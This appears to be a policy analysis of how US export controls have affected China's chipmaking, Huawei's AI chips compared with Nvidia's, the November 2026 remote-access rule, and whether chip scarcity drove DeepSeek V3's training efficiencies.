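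Threats to supply seem to have helped Chinese toolmakers only where a usable Chinese product already existed. Etching and deposition firms that had received state money for years gained customers quickly. Lithography machines faced the strictest controls, yet the 2015 target for immersion scanners passed without a Chinese machine in commercial use. Continued access to ASML's DUV scanners probably also slowed the development of Chinese ones. AI Futures Project judges that a Chinese factory still does better with an ASML scanner wherever it can get one. The MATCH Act would remove much of the competition from ASML, but it would also deprive SMIC of the servicing that keeps its advanced production lines running.

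### Mature and advanced chips

Chips at 28 nm and above go into cars, appliances and power supplies. China can still buy most of the foreign equipment for making them, and its own equipment has become more competitive. Chinese capacity for mature chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025 and now makes up about half of the world total, according to Shivakumar and colleagues. Costs may well have fallen, because production has grown so much and toolmakers face more competition. Low prices are weaker evidence of lower costs than they seem, because subsidised factories with spare capacity may sell below cost.

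The controls may have contributed by steering investment. Allen thinks China would have expanded its chip industry massively anyway, but that factories unable to buy advanced equipment bought more of the older kind. SMIC's recent results are consistent with this. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 90.8% of it from China, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The company credited AI-related demand, especially for power-management, speciality memory and controller chips, which factories typically make on mature processes.

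Cheap mature chips do not give China the capability that the controls were meant to deny. For advanced chips, published estimates still put SMIC's cost per working chip at several times TSMC's. American Affairs, a US policy journal, describes yields as low and inconsistent because Huawei's designs push the old scanners beyond what they were built for. Mature factories could help close that gap, because Chinese toolmakers can get the practice they need there. Aishengna's first scanners, for example, are starting on 28 nm lines.

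## Chinese AI chips, with and without access to Nvidia

In 2013 China's National University of Defense Technology completed Tianhe-2, then the fastest supercomputer in the world, using 80,000 Intel processors. The university planned to upgrade it with newer Intel processors in 2015. The US Commerce Department refused Intel a licence because it believed the university's supercomputers were helping nuclear weapons work, and it put the university on the Entity List. In June 2016 another Chinese supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, whose 40,960 processors were all Chinese, took first place in the world ranking. It ran at 93 petaflops (a petaflops is a million billion operations a second), nearly three times the speed of Tianhe-2.

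### Whether the refusal produced the Sunway chip

TaihuLight is very unlikely to have been China's answer to the refusal, although popular accounts often present it that way. It appeared in the ranking only 14 months after news of the refusal in April 2015. In that time, its builders would have had to design a 260-core processor, manufacture tens of thousands of working copies and assemble them into a tested machine. The state research centre behind TaihuLight had been designing processors for years, and in 2011 it had used its own 16-core processor in a supercomputer in Jinan. Development of the TaihuLight chip must have been well advanced by the time of the refusal, though the refusal may have won the project more money and attention.

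Tianhe-2 itself shows the effect of the refusal better. The university replaced the Intel accelerators with its own, the Matrix-2000. It had described that chip at a conference in July 2015, so work on it was also under way by then. The upgraded machine entered the ranking in 2018 at 61 petaflops, about three years after the planned date. The refusal therefore brought a domestic accelerator into service sooner than would otherwise have happened, but it delayed the university's faster computer.

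TaihuLight's processors calculated quickly but received data from memory slowly, a weakness that recurs in Chinese AI chips. On a benchmark that depends mostly on moving data, it reached 0.37 petaflops, compared with 0.58 for the older Tianhe-2.

### Ascend and the Nvidia chips of the same date

Training or running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and AI chips do many of these multiplications at once. Engineers usually compare the chips by their speed on 16-bit numbers, measured in teraflops (trillions of operations a second). Huawei announced its first training chip, the Ascend 910, in 2018 and began selling it in 2019. TSMC made the chip, but Huawei moved production of the Ascend line to SMIC after losing access to TSMC in 2020.

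The table compares each main Ascend chip with the best Nvidia chip on sale at the time. The figures are the makers' specifications or, for the 910B and 910C, analysts' estimates. The speed listed for the 950PR is half the speed Huawei announced for 8-bit numbers.

| Year | Huawei chip | Teraflops | Memory speed (TB/s) | Nvidia chip | Teraflops | Memory speed (TB/s) | Nvidia's speed as a multiple of Huawei's |
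|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ascend 910 | 256 | 1.2 | V100 | 125 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2023 | Ascend 910B | About 320 | 1.6 | H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 3.1 |
| 2025 | Ascend 910C | About 780 | 3.2 | B200 | 2,500 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| 2026 | Ascend 950PR | About 500 | 1.6 | B300 | 2,500 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

In 2019, Huawei had a chip, made by TSMC, that was twice as fast on paper as Nvidia's V100. This somewhat overstates Huawei's lead, because the V100 was two years old and Nvidia released its 312-teraflop successor the following spring. Still, Huawei was a serious competitor before it lost TSMC as its manufacturer, and its chips have been at least three times slower than Nvidia's ever since. In Senate testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith notes that Huawei's 950PR, then three months on the market, still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

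Nvidia's pace makes the gap hard to close. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their release prices doubled only every 5.03 years. The price of a given amount of speed therefore fell by about 29% a year, a continuous rate of 0.35. This happens to be the rate at which the sped-up domestic producer in the opening section's example never catches up with the import. The speed of Huawei's fastest chip doubled about every three and a half years between the Ascend 910 and the 910C, and the 910C reached its speed by joining two pieces of silicon in one package.

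A chip's speed in use can also differ from its specification. On paper, the 910C has 79% of the H100's speed. *The Chip Paradox*, an essay by jeffxiong arguing that US sanctions built China's AI industry, puts it at roughly 60% when running finished models, but gives no source. Nvidia's software has been in use for nearly two decades, and programmers have had much less time to tune their code for Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Huawei decided in August 2025 to release CANN as open source.

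### Memory and output

Fast AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. HBM matters most when a model is generating text, because the chip has to read the active part of the model from memory for each new token (a word or part of a word). If that part takes up 70 gigabytes, a chip that reads 1.6 terabytes a second can produce at most about 23 tokens a second for one user, and one that reads 8 terabytes a second can produce at most about 114, regardless of how fast they calculate.

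Three firms, two Korean and one American, make nearly all of the world's HBM, and the United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024. Huawei had stockpiled foreign HBM before then. Huawei says it designed the 950PR's memory itself, and that memory is half as fast as the 910C's. So a chip with fully domestic memory may be slower in some respects than its predecessor, even though it contains more Chinese technology.

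Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while the press reported a few months later that it planned to make 600,000 of the 910C alone in 2026. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in 2025 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million Ascend processor dies for companies acting on Huawei's behalf, enough for about a million 910Cs. As long as that stock lasts, sales of Ascend chips overstate what Chinese factories can produce. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who favours controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's output was about 5% of Nvidia's in computing power and would fall to 2% by 2027.

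Huawei has several domestic rivals. Cambricon, a Beijing company that once designed the AI circuits in Huawei's phones, had planned to deliver about half a million AI chips in 2026, according to press reports. Alibaba and Baidu design chips for their own data centres and sell some to others. Most of these firms need SMIC's advanced production lines, where yields are low, so if one company gets more chips, another may get fewer.

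Chinese chips have taken a large part of the home market. jeffxiong puts their share at 17% in 2023. eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* cites figures from the research firm IDC that give Chinese companies 41% of the country's AI server market in 2025 and Nvidia 55%. Share of sales does not measure computing power, because an Nvidia chip usually does more work than its domestic competitor.

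### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei compensates for slow chips mainly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of its 910C chips so closely that they work almost as one computer, which reaches 300 petaflops. Nvidia's comparable product, the GB200 NVL72, joins 72 chips and reaches 180 petaflops, so Huawei uses 5.3 times as many chips to get 1.7 times the speed.

As with India's parallel computers, the chips lose time exchanging partial results, so the links between them have to be fast. Nvidia can join its 72 chips with copper cables inside one cabinet. Huawei's system fills 16 cabinets, which are too far apart for copper to carry data at those speeds. It therefore needs thousands of optical links, which cost more and use more power.

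jeffxiong reports that CloudMatrix draws 4.1 times as much electricity as the NVL72, which works out at about 2.5 times as much for each operation. At 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, running one flat out for a year would cost about $300,000, less than 4% of its reported price. Electricity is therefore a tolerable expense wherever there is enough of it, and China has plenty. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate China as the leader in energy for AI and the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors.

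A cluster with more chips also has more frequent failures. If each chip fails once in 50,000 hours on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure every half hour. Matching that cluster's total speed with chips a third as fast takes 300,000 chips, which at the same failure rate would have a failure every ten minutes. Each failure can interrupt a training run.

The prices below come from press reports from 2024 and 2025. The last two columns show price divided by computing speed and price divided by memory speed.

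| Product | Reported price | Per teraflops | Per GB/s of memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 (2024) | $14,000 | $93 | $3.50 |
| Ascend 910B (2024) | $17,000 | $52 | $10 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 (2025) | $3 million | $17 | $5 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 (2025) | $8.2 million | $27 | $7 |

Nvidia weakened its H20 chip to comply with US export controls. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's computing power but keeps very fast memory. In 2024, a Chinese buyer could therefore get cheaper computing power from Huawei and cheaper memory bandwidth from Nvidia, so the better purchase depended on the job. Compared with an unweakened Nvidia product, Huawei's system of linked chips cost about 60% more per unit of computing power and about 30% more per unit of memory bandwidth.

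These gaps are smaller than the differences in manufacturing cost. According to jeffxiong, an equivalent chip costs two to three times as much to make in China as at TSMC or Samsung. Nvidia keeps roughly three quarters of its revenue as gross profit, so a competitor with much higher costs can nearly match its prices by accepting a thinner margin. Nvidia could afford to cut its prices if it faced such a competitor in an open market.

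Linking chips together can make up for their lower quality, but it requires more of them. That may matter little to a country that can make unlimited numbers of mediocre chips, but each CloudMatrix uses 768 large dies from factories that are already full.

### When Washington let Nvidia sell again

If losing access to Nvidia's chips speeds up Chinese chipmaking, regaining it should slow chipmaking down. The US government has changed its policy often enough to allow a rough test of this.

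In October 2022 the United States banned sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. Nvidia designed slower versions, the United States banned those a year later, and Nvidia then designed the H20. In April 2025 the United States required a licence for the H20 too, which stopped sales. It relented in July and agreed in August to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. By then China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April, but only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October, when sales were legal again.

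President Trump then offered a much better chip, the H200, which calculates 6.7 times as fast as the H20. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that, with this change, the fastest chip under control would be 3.54 times as fast as the fastest one China could buy, down from 23.6 times. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review export applications one by one. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and imposed a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States from Taiwan.

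Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on them in 2026 if sales were allowed, up from about $12 billion in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*. But China's industry ministry told companies in December 2025 to apply for permission and explain why no domestic chip would do, according to jeffxiong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while 600,000 were held in Hong Kong. Nvidia's licensed sales to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. The chips held in Hong Kong had more than half as much computing power as Chinese firms were expected to be renting abroad at the end of 2026.

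On 17 November Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia for a few weeks after Jensen Huang briefly resigned, said the company had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume, but gave no reason.

So the test never really took place, because Beijing restricted the chip imports it depended on. The restrictions are still some evidence, since officials who turn away chips that their own companies want to buy presumably believe that imports would hold domestic chipmakers back. jeffxiong reads the permit rule as a sign of confidence in those chipmakers. The Institute for Progress (IFP) raises the possibility that Beijing was restricting weaker chips as leverage to obtain the B30A, a more powerful Nvidia product. Beijing could have had both motives, and the permit rule served both by admitting imports only where they did not replace a Chinese product.

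Beijing's restrictions show that a government can protect its home market without foreign export controls, which complicates the argument that such controls create a protected market. But Beijing didn't do so before 2022, when Nvidia had nearly all the Chinese market, and the policy would have been much harder to defend to Chinese technology companies while American supply seemed secure. The American controls, and Washington's frequent changes to them, probably made Beijing's protection possible.

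Unrestricted imports of the H200 might have changed little in the short run. SMIC's production lines were already full, so Huawei could have lost some orders and still sold everything it made. Imports would slow domestic production only once they left factories idle or led investors to build fewer, and neither could have happened within ten months.

### What Huawei and Nvidia say

Nvidia and Huawei both say that the controls have helped Chinese chipmakers. Xu Zhijun, a chairman of Huawei, said in 2026 that American restrictions had unintentionally strengthened China's whole chip supply chain (ChinaTechNews, *Huawei chairman says US sanctions unintentionally triggered China’s massive semiconductor supply chain*, 2026). Huawei sells chips in the market that the controls closed to Nvidia. It also gains if Washington concludes that controls are futile, and it has reason to present itself to Beijing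 as the company that made good use of them.

Nvidia wants to sell to China again. Huang said in April 2026 that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). A company spokesperson told Wccftech, in *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*, that controls had "forfeited the world's second largest commercial market to foreign competitors". Sales also have critics, and The Cipher Brief reports a warning that American companies selling under revenue-sharing deals might finance the Chinese technology meant to make their own obsolete.

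Market share supports the two companies' view, since Huawei's Ascend business is surely larger than it would have been with Nvidia competing freely. Xu's claim about the supply chain also has some support, as Huawei replaced more than 13,000 components with domestic ones, according to jeffxiong. But Huawei's chips compare less well with the best available than they did in 2019. If Huawei could still use TSMC, it would probably have a smaller share of the Chinese market and a considerably better chip.

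### The rule of 16 November 2026

The Commerce Department issued its rule on rented computing power on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the aim is to stop companies from "countries of concern" training advanced models on American chips.

Chips need a licence to go to a data centre that supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it works with. An H100 scores 15,832, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, far too few to train a leading model. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.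 Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt, which spares part of ByteDance's business.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. Nanos and colleagues use trade statistics to show why officials distrusted these routes. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China, because Taiwan records the first destination and China records where the goods were made. Many of the servers are ordinary, but those coming through Indonesia and Malaysia are worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and only AI servers sell for that much.

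Within days, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips, and banks suspended loans. On 23 November the Commerce Department put seven Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

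Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from China. In May the Carnegie Endowment (2026) had warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to rent in America. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that passed the House in January, would let the Commerce Department block Chinese firms from remotely using data centres either in the United States or abroad.

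China's Commerce Ministry said on 17 November that it firmly opposed the rule. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, Tao (2026) reports that Chinese analysts expected the rule to hurt training more than everyday use. One of them, Ma Jihua, thought a long halt in H200 shipments would speed up the switch to domestic chips. Another, Xiang Ligang, conceded that the gap between the best Chinese and American models could last for some time. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the Chinese lag could reach nine months, a modest change if Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution is right that American laboratories were already six to nine months ahead.

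### How large the gap in computing power could become

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, estimates what strict enforcement would do. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can use, wherever it is. In one scenario, the US government stops smuggling, limits remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. In the other, it makes a deal with China that lets Chinese firms rent computing power through large American cloud companies.

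Strict enforcement doubles the American lead in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. Under a deal, the lead peaks at 7 times that year. By 2030 the result depends heavily on how many chips China can make:

| US policy | US lead in 2030, weak Chinese production | US lead in 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |
| Deal on remote access | 5 times | 3 times |

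If American computing power in 2030 is the same under either policy and counts as 100, these ratios give Chinese firms 6 under strict enforcement with weak domestic production and 20 with strong production. Under a deal, they have 20 and 33, respectively. Strong domestic production and access to American chips are therefore each worth about 14 points to China.

This gives a rough measure of how much innovation enforcement would have to induce to backfire. If China's production would be weak under a deal but strict enforcement would make it strong, Chinese firms would have 20 in both cases. Enforcement would then have gained the United States nothing by 2030, although Chinese firms would have had much less computing power in 2027 than under a deal. With any smaller response, China would have less than under a deal. If production would be strong under either policy, enforcement would leave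 Chinese firms with 20 instead of 33.

Rhodium Group considers a muddled path between the two policies most likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. Other recent estimates of the present gap are similar to the one Rhodium starts from. Wang puts the American advantage at roughly seven times in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts it at nine times. Such figures can differ simply because not every analyst counts rented or smuggled chips.

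The strong-production case requires many more chips from factories that still depend on foreign machines. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which wants tighter controls, attributes both China's weak chips and its reliance on foreign data centres to the shortage of chipmaking equipment. If so, the size of the gap in 2030 will depend less on how much Chinese firms want domestic chips than on whether SMIC and its competitors can get enough ASML scanners or substitutes for them.

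## DeepSeek and efficient training on restricted chips

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that did about as well as leading American models on many tests. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia made for China after the first American controls, and said the training cost $5.6 million. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, followed on 20 January 2025, and a week later Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a day. Many commentators concluded that Chinese engineers had learned to do without the best chips because of the controls. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the company's methods in enough detail to check which of them were related to the H800's limits.

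### What the H800 lacked

An H800 calculates as fast as an H100 for AI training, but Nvidia slowed it in two other ways to comply with the American rule of October 2022. It reduced the speed of 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations and AI developers hardly need. It also cut the speed of NVLink, the connection between the eight chips in a server, from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by DeepSeek's engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025).

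The rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and connection speed, so slowing the connection was enough to make the chip legal. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that the officials who wrote the rule had expected Nvidia to need years to design a chip just under the limits. Nvidia instead modified its existing chips and sold the modified versions in China until Washington banned them in October 2023.

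Connection speed matters because a large model has to be split among many chips, which lose time whenever they wait for one another's results.

### How V3 saves calculation, memory and waiting time

The largest reduction in computation comes from a design called a mixture of experts. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on every token. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router that picks the eight with the highest scores for each token. One more expert handles every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or 5.5%, on each token. Training it takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from the American company Meta.

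A router may send most tokens to a few experts, leaving the chips that hold the others idle. Earlier developers discouraged this with a penalty during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek adds a bonus to each expert's score, lowering the bonus when the expert is overloaded and raising it when the expert is underused.

V3 also needs less memory for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. A model generating text normally stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token so far. V3 compresses them into one much shorter list, stores only that, and works out the keys and values from it when needed. This takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama. For a document of 128,000 tokens, V3 needs 9 of an H800's 80 gigabytes, while Llama needs 66. Training doesn't require this store, so the saving comes mainly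 when the model is generating text.

The third method is 8-bit arithmetic. Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers. Using 8 bits halves the memory and in theory doubles the speed, but an 8-bit number can take only 256 different values. Engineers scale each list of numbers to fit the available range, so a single very large number can make small ones round to zero, as 0.001 does when the largest value in the list is 1,000. DeepSeek scales the numbers in small groups, often of 128, so an outlier affects only its own group.

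The H800 also loses accuracy when it adds up long lists of 8-bit products, with an error of almost 2% in one of DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek's code therefore moves the running total into a more precise format after every 128 products. In trial runs on two smaller models, training error stayed within 0.25% of that of 16-bit training.

The last method deals with waiting. V3's experts sit on 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens constantly travel between them, and DeepSeek found that this took about as long as the calculation itself. If the chips do one after the other, the two times add up. If they do both at once, only the longer one counts:

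time without overlap = calculation + communication

time with full overlap = the longer of the two

When calculation and data transfer take equal time, fully overlapping them halves the total time. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, comes close to full overlap by calculating on one batch of data while another is in transit. With this method, 20 of each chip's 132 processing units move data instead of calculating. DeepSeek also limits each token to experts on at most four servers, so that fewer copies of it cross the slower cables between servers.

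The most direct effect of the H800's reduced link speed was that DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits each multiplication among several chips, which then exchange results many times per layer. Zhao and colleagues explain that the H800's slow NVLink made this technique inefficient, and that DeepSeek saved memory in other ways so it could train without it.

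| Method | What it saves | Does it answer the H800's slow links? | Would it pay on an H100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Calculation | No, it adds communication | Yes |
| Compressed attention memory | Memory | No | Yes |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Calculation, memory and some data traffic | Partly | Yes |
| Overlapped communication | Waiting time | Partly | Yes, though probably less |
| At most four servers per token | Traffic between servers | Only indirectly | Yes |
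| No tensor parallelism | Traffic within a server | Yes | Often not |

The limit of four servers does not appear to be a response to the export rule, because it reduces traffic on the cables between servers, which Nvidia had not slowed down. An H100 cluster has the same bottleneck between servers, and its faster NVLink would make the method work even better.

Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s to train Llama, and DeepSeek used 2.79 million on H800s to train V3, about 11 times fewer. Both companies trained on around 15 trillion tokens, but V3's mixture of experts needs 9.8 times fewer operations per token, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. The 8-bit arithmetic and the communication methods allowed each of DeepSeek's chips to do slightly more work per hour than Meta's, despite slower links and a design that needs far more communication.

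### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek calculated its cost by adding up three stages of training and assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip:

(2,664,000 + 119,000 + 5,000) hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The first stage was the main training run on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took less than two months. The second let V3 handle longer text. The third, post-training, trained it to follow instructions and accounts for only $10,000.

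The technical report states that the figure covers only the official training of V3. It leaves out:

- earlier research and test runs on designs, methods and data;
- salaries, data and the cost of setting up the infrastructure;
- the development of the R1-series model whose answers V3 learned from in post-training;
- the chips needed to serve users afterwards.

Somebody must also own the chips that are rented by the hour. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 of them would cost $61 million. According to CSIS, SemiAnalysis cited unnamed sources in estimating that DeepSeek and its parent company had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

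The $5.6 million figure is still useful for comparing training runs. By the same method, Llama 3.1 405B cost about $62 million. But the $5.6 million figure is a poor measure of domestic cost, because a Chinese company starting from nothing would have had to pay for everything on the list, and V3 did not use domestic chips.

### Whether scarcity produced the methods

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls pushed DeepSeek to train its models more efficiently. Companies with vast computing power feel less pressure to use it well, whereas DeepSeek's engineers looked for efficient methods because they knew they could not simply add more of the best chips. The article adds that China will have both the methods and the chips once it makes advanced chips of its own. The law professor Angela Zhang (2025) likewise wrote that the restrictions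 had "the opposite effect" from the one intended.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave this argument some support in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said the company studied new model structures to get more capability from limited resources. Zhao and colleagues also describe several choices as responses to the H800's constraints. DeepSeek's network could have connected 16,384 chips, but the company installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints."

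The dates fit less well with the idea that export controls induced these techniques. Google used a mixture of experts for translation in 2020, and the French company Mistral described a mixture-of-experts language model in a January 2024 paper, as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out. According to Liang, DeepSeek's compressed attention memory began with a young researcher who had studied how attention mechanisms were evolving and wanted to design an alternative. A team then spent months getting it to work. Liang did not mention chip supply in that answer.

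DeepSeek also had more chips than the argument implies. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s by mid-2022, before the controls, when only four other companies in China had as many. High-Flyer had long worked to make its computers faster, because small delays cost a trading firm money. Heim and Huang, two policy researchers, suggest that DeepSeek may have needed this many chips to find its efficient methods, since engineers find them by trial and error.

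The chip controls were also not strict when DeepSeek bought its H800s. CSIS cites reporting that these chips were so close to the originals that there was practically no demand for large-scale smuggling. A stricter rule in 2022 might have left DeepSeek with something like the far weaker H20. V3 is therefore weak evidence about whether Chinese developers would invent more or fall behind under strict controls.

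"Money has never been the problem for us," Liang said in the 2024 interview; "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He had a reason to say so because he wanted more chips, but he also kept buying what he could get. In the same interview he estimated that China's best developers needed four times as much computing power as the world's best for the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training and another factor of two to less efficient use of data, although CSIS presents a similar remark as a complaint about the H800. If he was right, Chinese developers were still less efficient than the leaders almost two years after the first controls, when scarcity should already have been making them more efficient.

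RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), which Heim co-wrote, adds that if less computing power led to better innovation, small start-ups would lead the field. This argument is less convincing than the other replies, because small start-ups also lack staff and money. A moderate shortage of computing power at a rich, skilled company could have quite different effects from a severe one at a poor company.

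The H800 probably influenced the details of V3's training more than its overall design. With H100s, DeepSeek's engineers would have had less reason to write special communication code or give up tensor parallelism. These are the kind of inventions that Hicks expected to be profitable only under the new conditions. The mixture-of-experts design, which accounts for most of the saving, would have been useful on any chip.

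### How fast efficiency was rising anyway

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance. RAND puts the long-run rate at a halving every eight months, or a 262,000-fold reduction over 12 years. That is 2.8-fold a year, close to the threefold rate that CSIS cites from the research institute Epoch AI. More recent estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026).

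The difference greatly affects how long a control stays useful. Suppose a target country has a tenth of the computing power that a certain capability requires today. Without any more chips, it can reach that capability in about 25 months if efficiency improves threefold a year, or in less than seven months if efficiency improves 60-fold a year. The leading country will also have advanced by then, so although a chip control delays any fixed capability only briefly, it can preserve a lead for much longer.

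At RAND's rate, an 11-fold saving takes about 28 months, but DeepSeek released V3 only five months after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Part of the saving reflects Meta's choice of a dense design when the mixture-of-experts alternative was already available, so the comparison overstates how much V3 accelerated progress. It would be fairer to compare V3 with the closed models it roughly matched, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, but OpenAI does not publish how much computing power it used. CSIS judges that DeepSeek's gains continued existing trends, and that the surprise was that they came from a Chinese laboratory.

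### What researchers can discover with few chips

Finding efficient methods takes experiments, and experiments need chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing power such experiments have used. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, listed 36 innovations that went into the main training stage of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he found the paper that introduced it, added up the computation used in its experiments, and recorded the combined speed of the chips the researchers used.

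Some famous results took little computation. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used about 4 × 10^19 operations on eight chips. One H100 running at 40% of its rated speed could repeat that work in little more than a day. Other work needs many chips, but only briefly. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's data among chips, took a negligible number of operations, but the experiments used hardware with the combined speed of about 50 H100s. A quarter of the 36 innovations needed negligible computation.

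Barnett estimates that limiting researchers to the total computation OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would limiting their hardware to the speed of eight H100s. He concludes that American controls on AI hardware are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which already have far more computing power than these limits allow.

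The computing requirements for innovations are rising, though. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of computation, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. If this continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will require around 1,000 H100s. A Chinese company could still find that many, but it would have to divert them from training or serving its models.

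The count probably understates how much computing power the research took. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often the later, much larger runs that show a method still works in a big model. The count also treats every innovation as equally valuable, so half of the innovations could account for much less than half of the progress. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would use them more carefully. Barnett accepts that "scarcity breeds creativity" may change which methods they look for, but his data can't be used to test this because they come from years when leading laboratories had plenty of chips. His result is evidence that controls fail to stop this kind of research, but not that they speed it up.

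Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, address the question of value. They separate advances that help at any scale, which they call compute-independent, from compute-dependent ones, which bring most of their benefit in large models. They measure each by its compute-equivalent gain:

gain = computing power the old method needs / computing power the new method needs

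A gain of 2 means the new method reaches the same performance with half the computing power. The paper estimated gains from published results, then tested five of the methods by training two small language models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each.

| Advance | What it does | Type | Gain from published results | Gain in smaller test model | Gain in larger test model |
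|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Processes all tokens of a text at once | Dependent | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Uses part of the model for each token | Dependent | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | Relates each token to only some earlier ones | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Shares stored keys and values | Dependent | About 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
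| Rotary embeddings | Record the order of tokens | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps numbers in a stable range | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Moves less data within the chip | Independent | 1, but runs 2–4 times faster | 1.06 | 1.00 |

The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and had almost no effect on the larger one, while two of the three compute-independent methods clearly helped both. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware controls can't stop all progress, because a country whose chip supply was frozen could still benefit from compute-independent methods.

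The results are also a good argument for export controls, because the largest gains in the table all come from compute-dependent methods. A developer with few chips can read about these methods, or even invent them, and still gain little from them. For example, the transformer's inventors needed only eight chips to discover it, but companies needed thousands to get most of its value.

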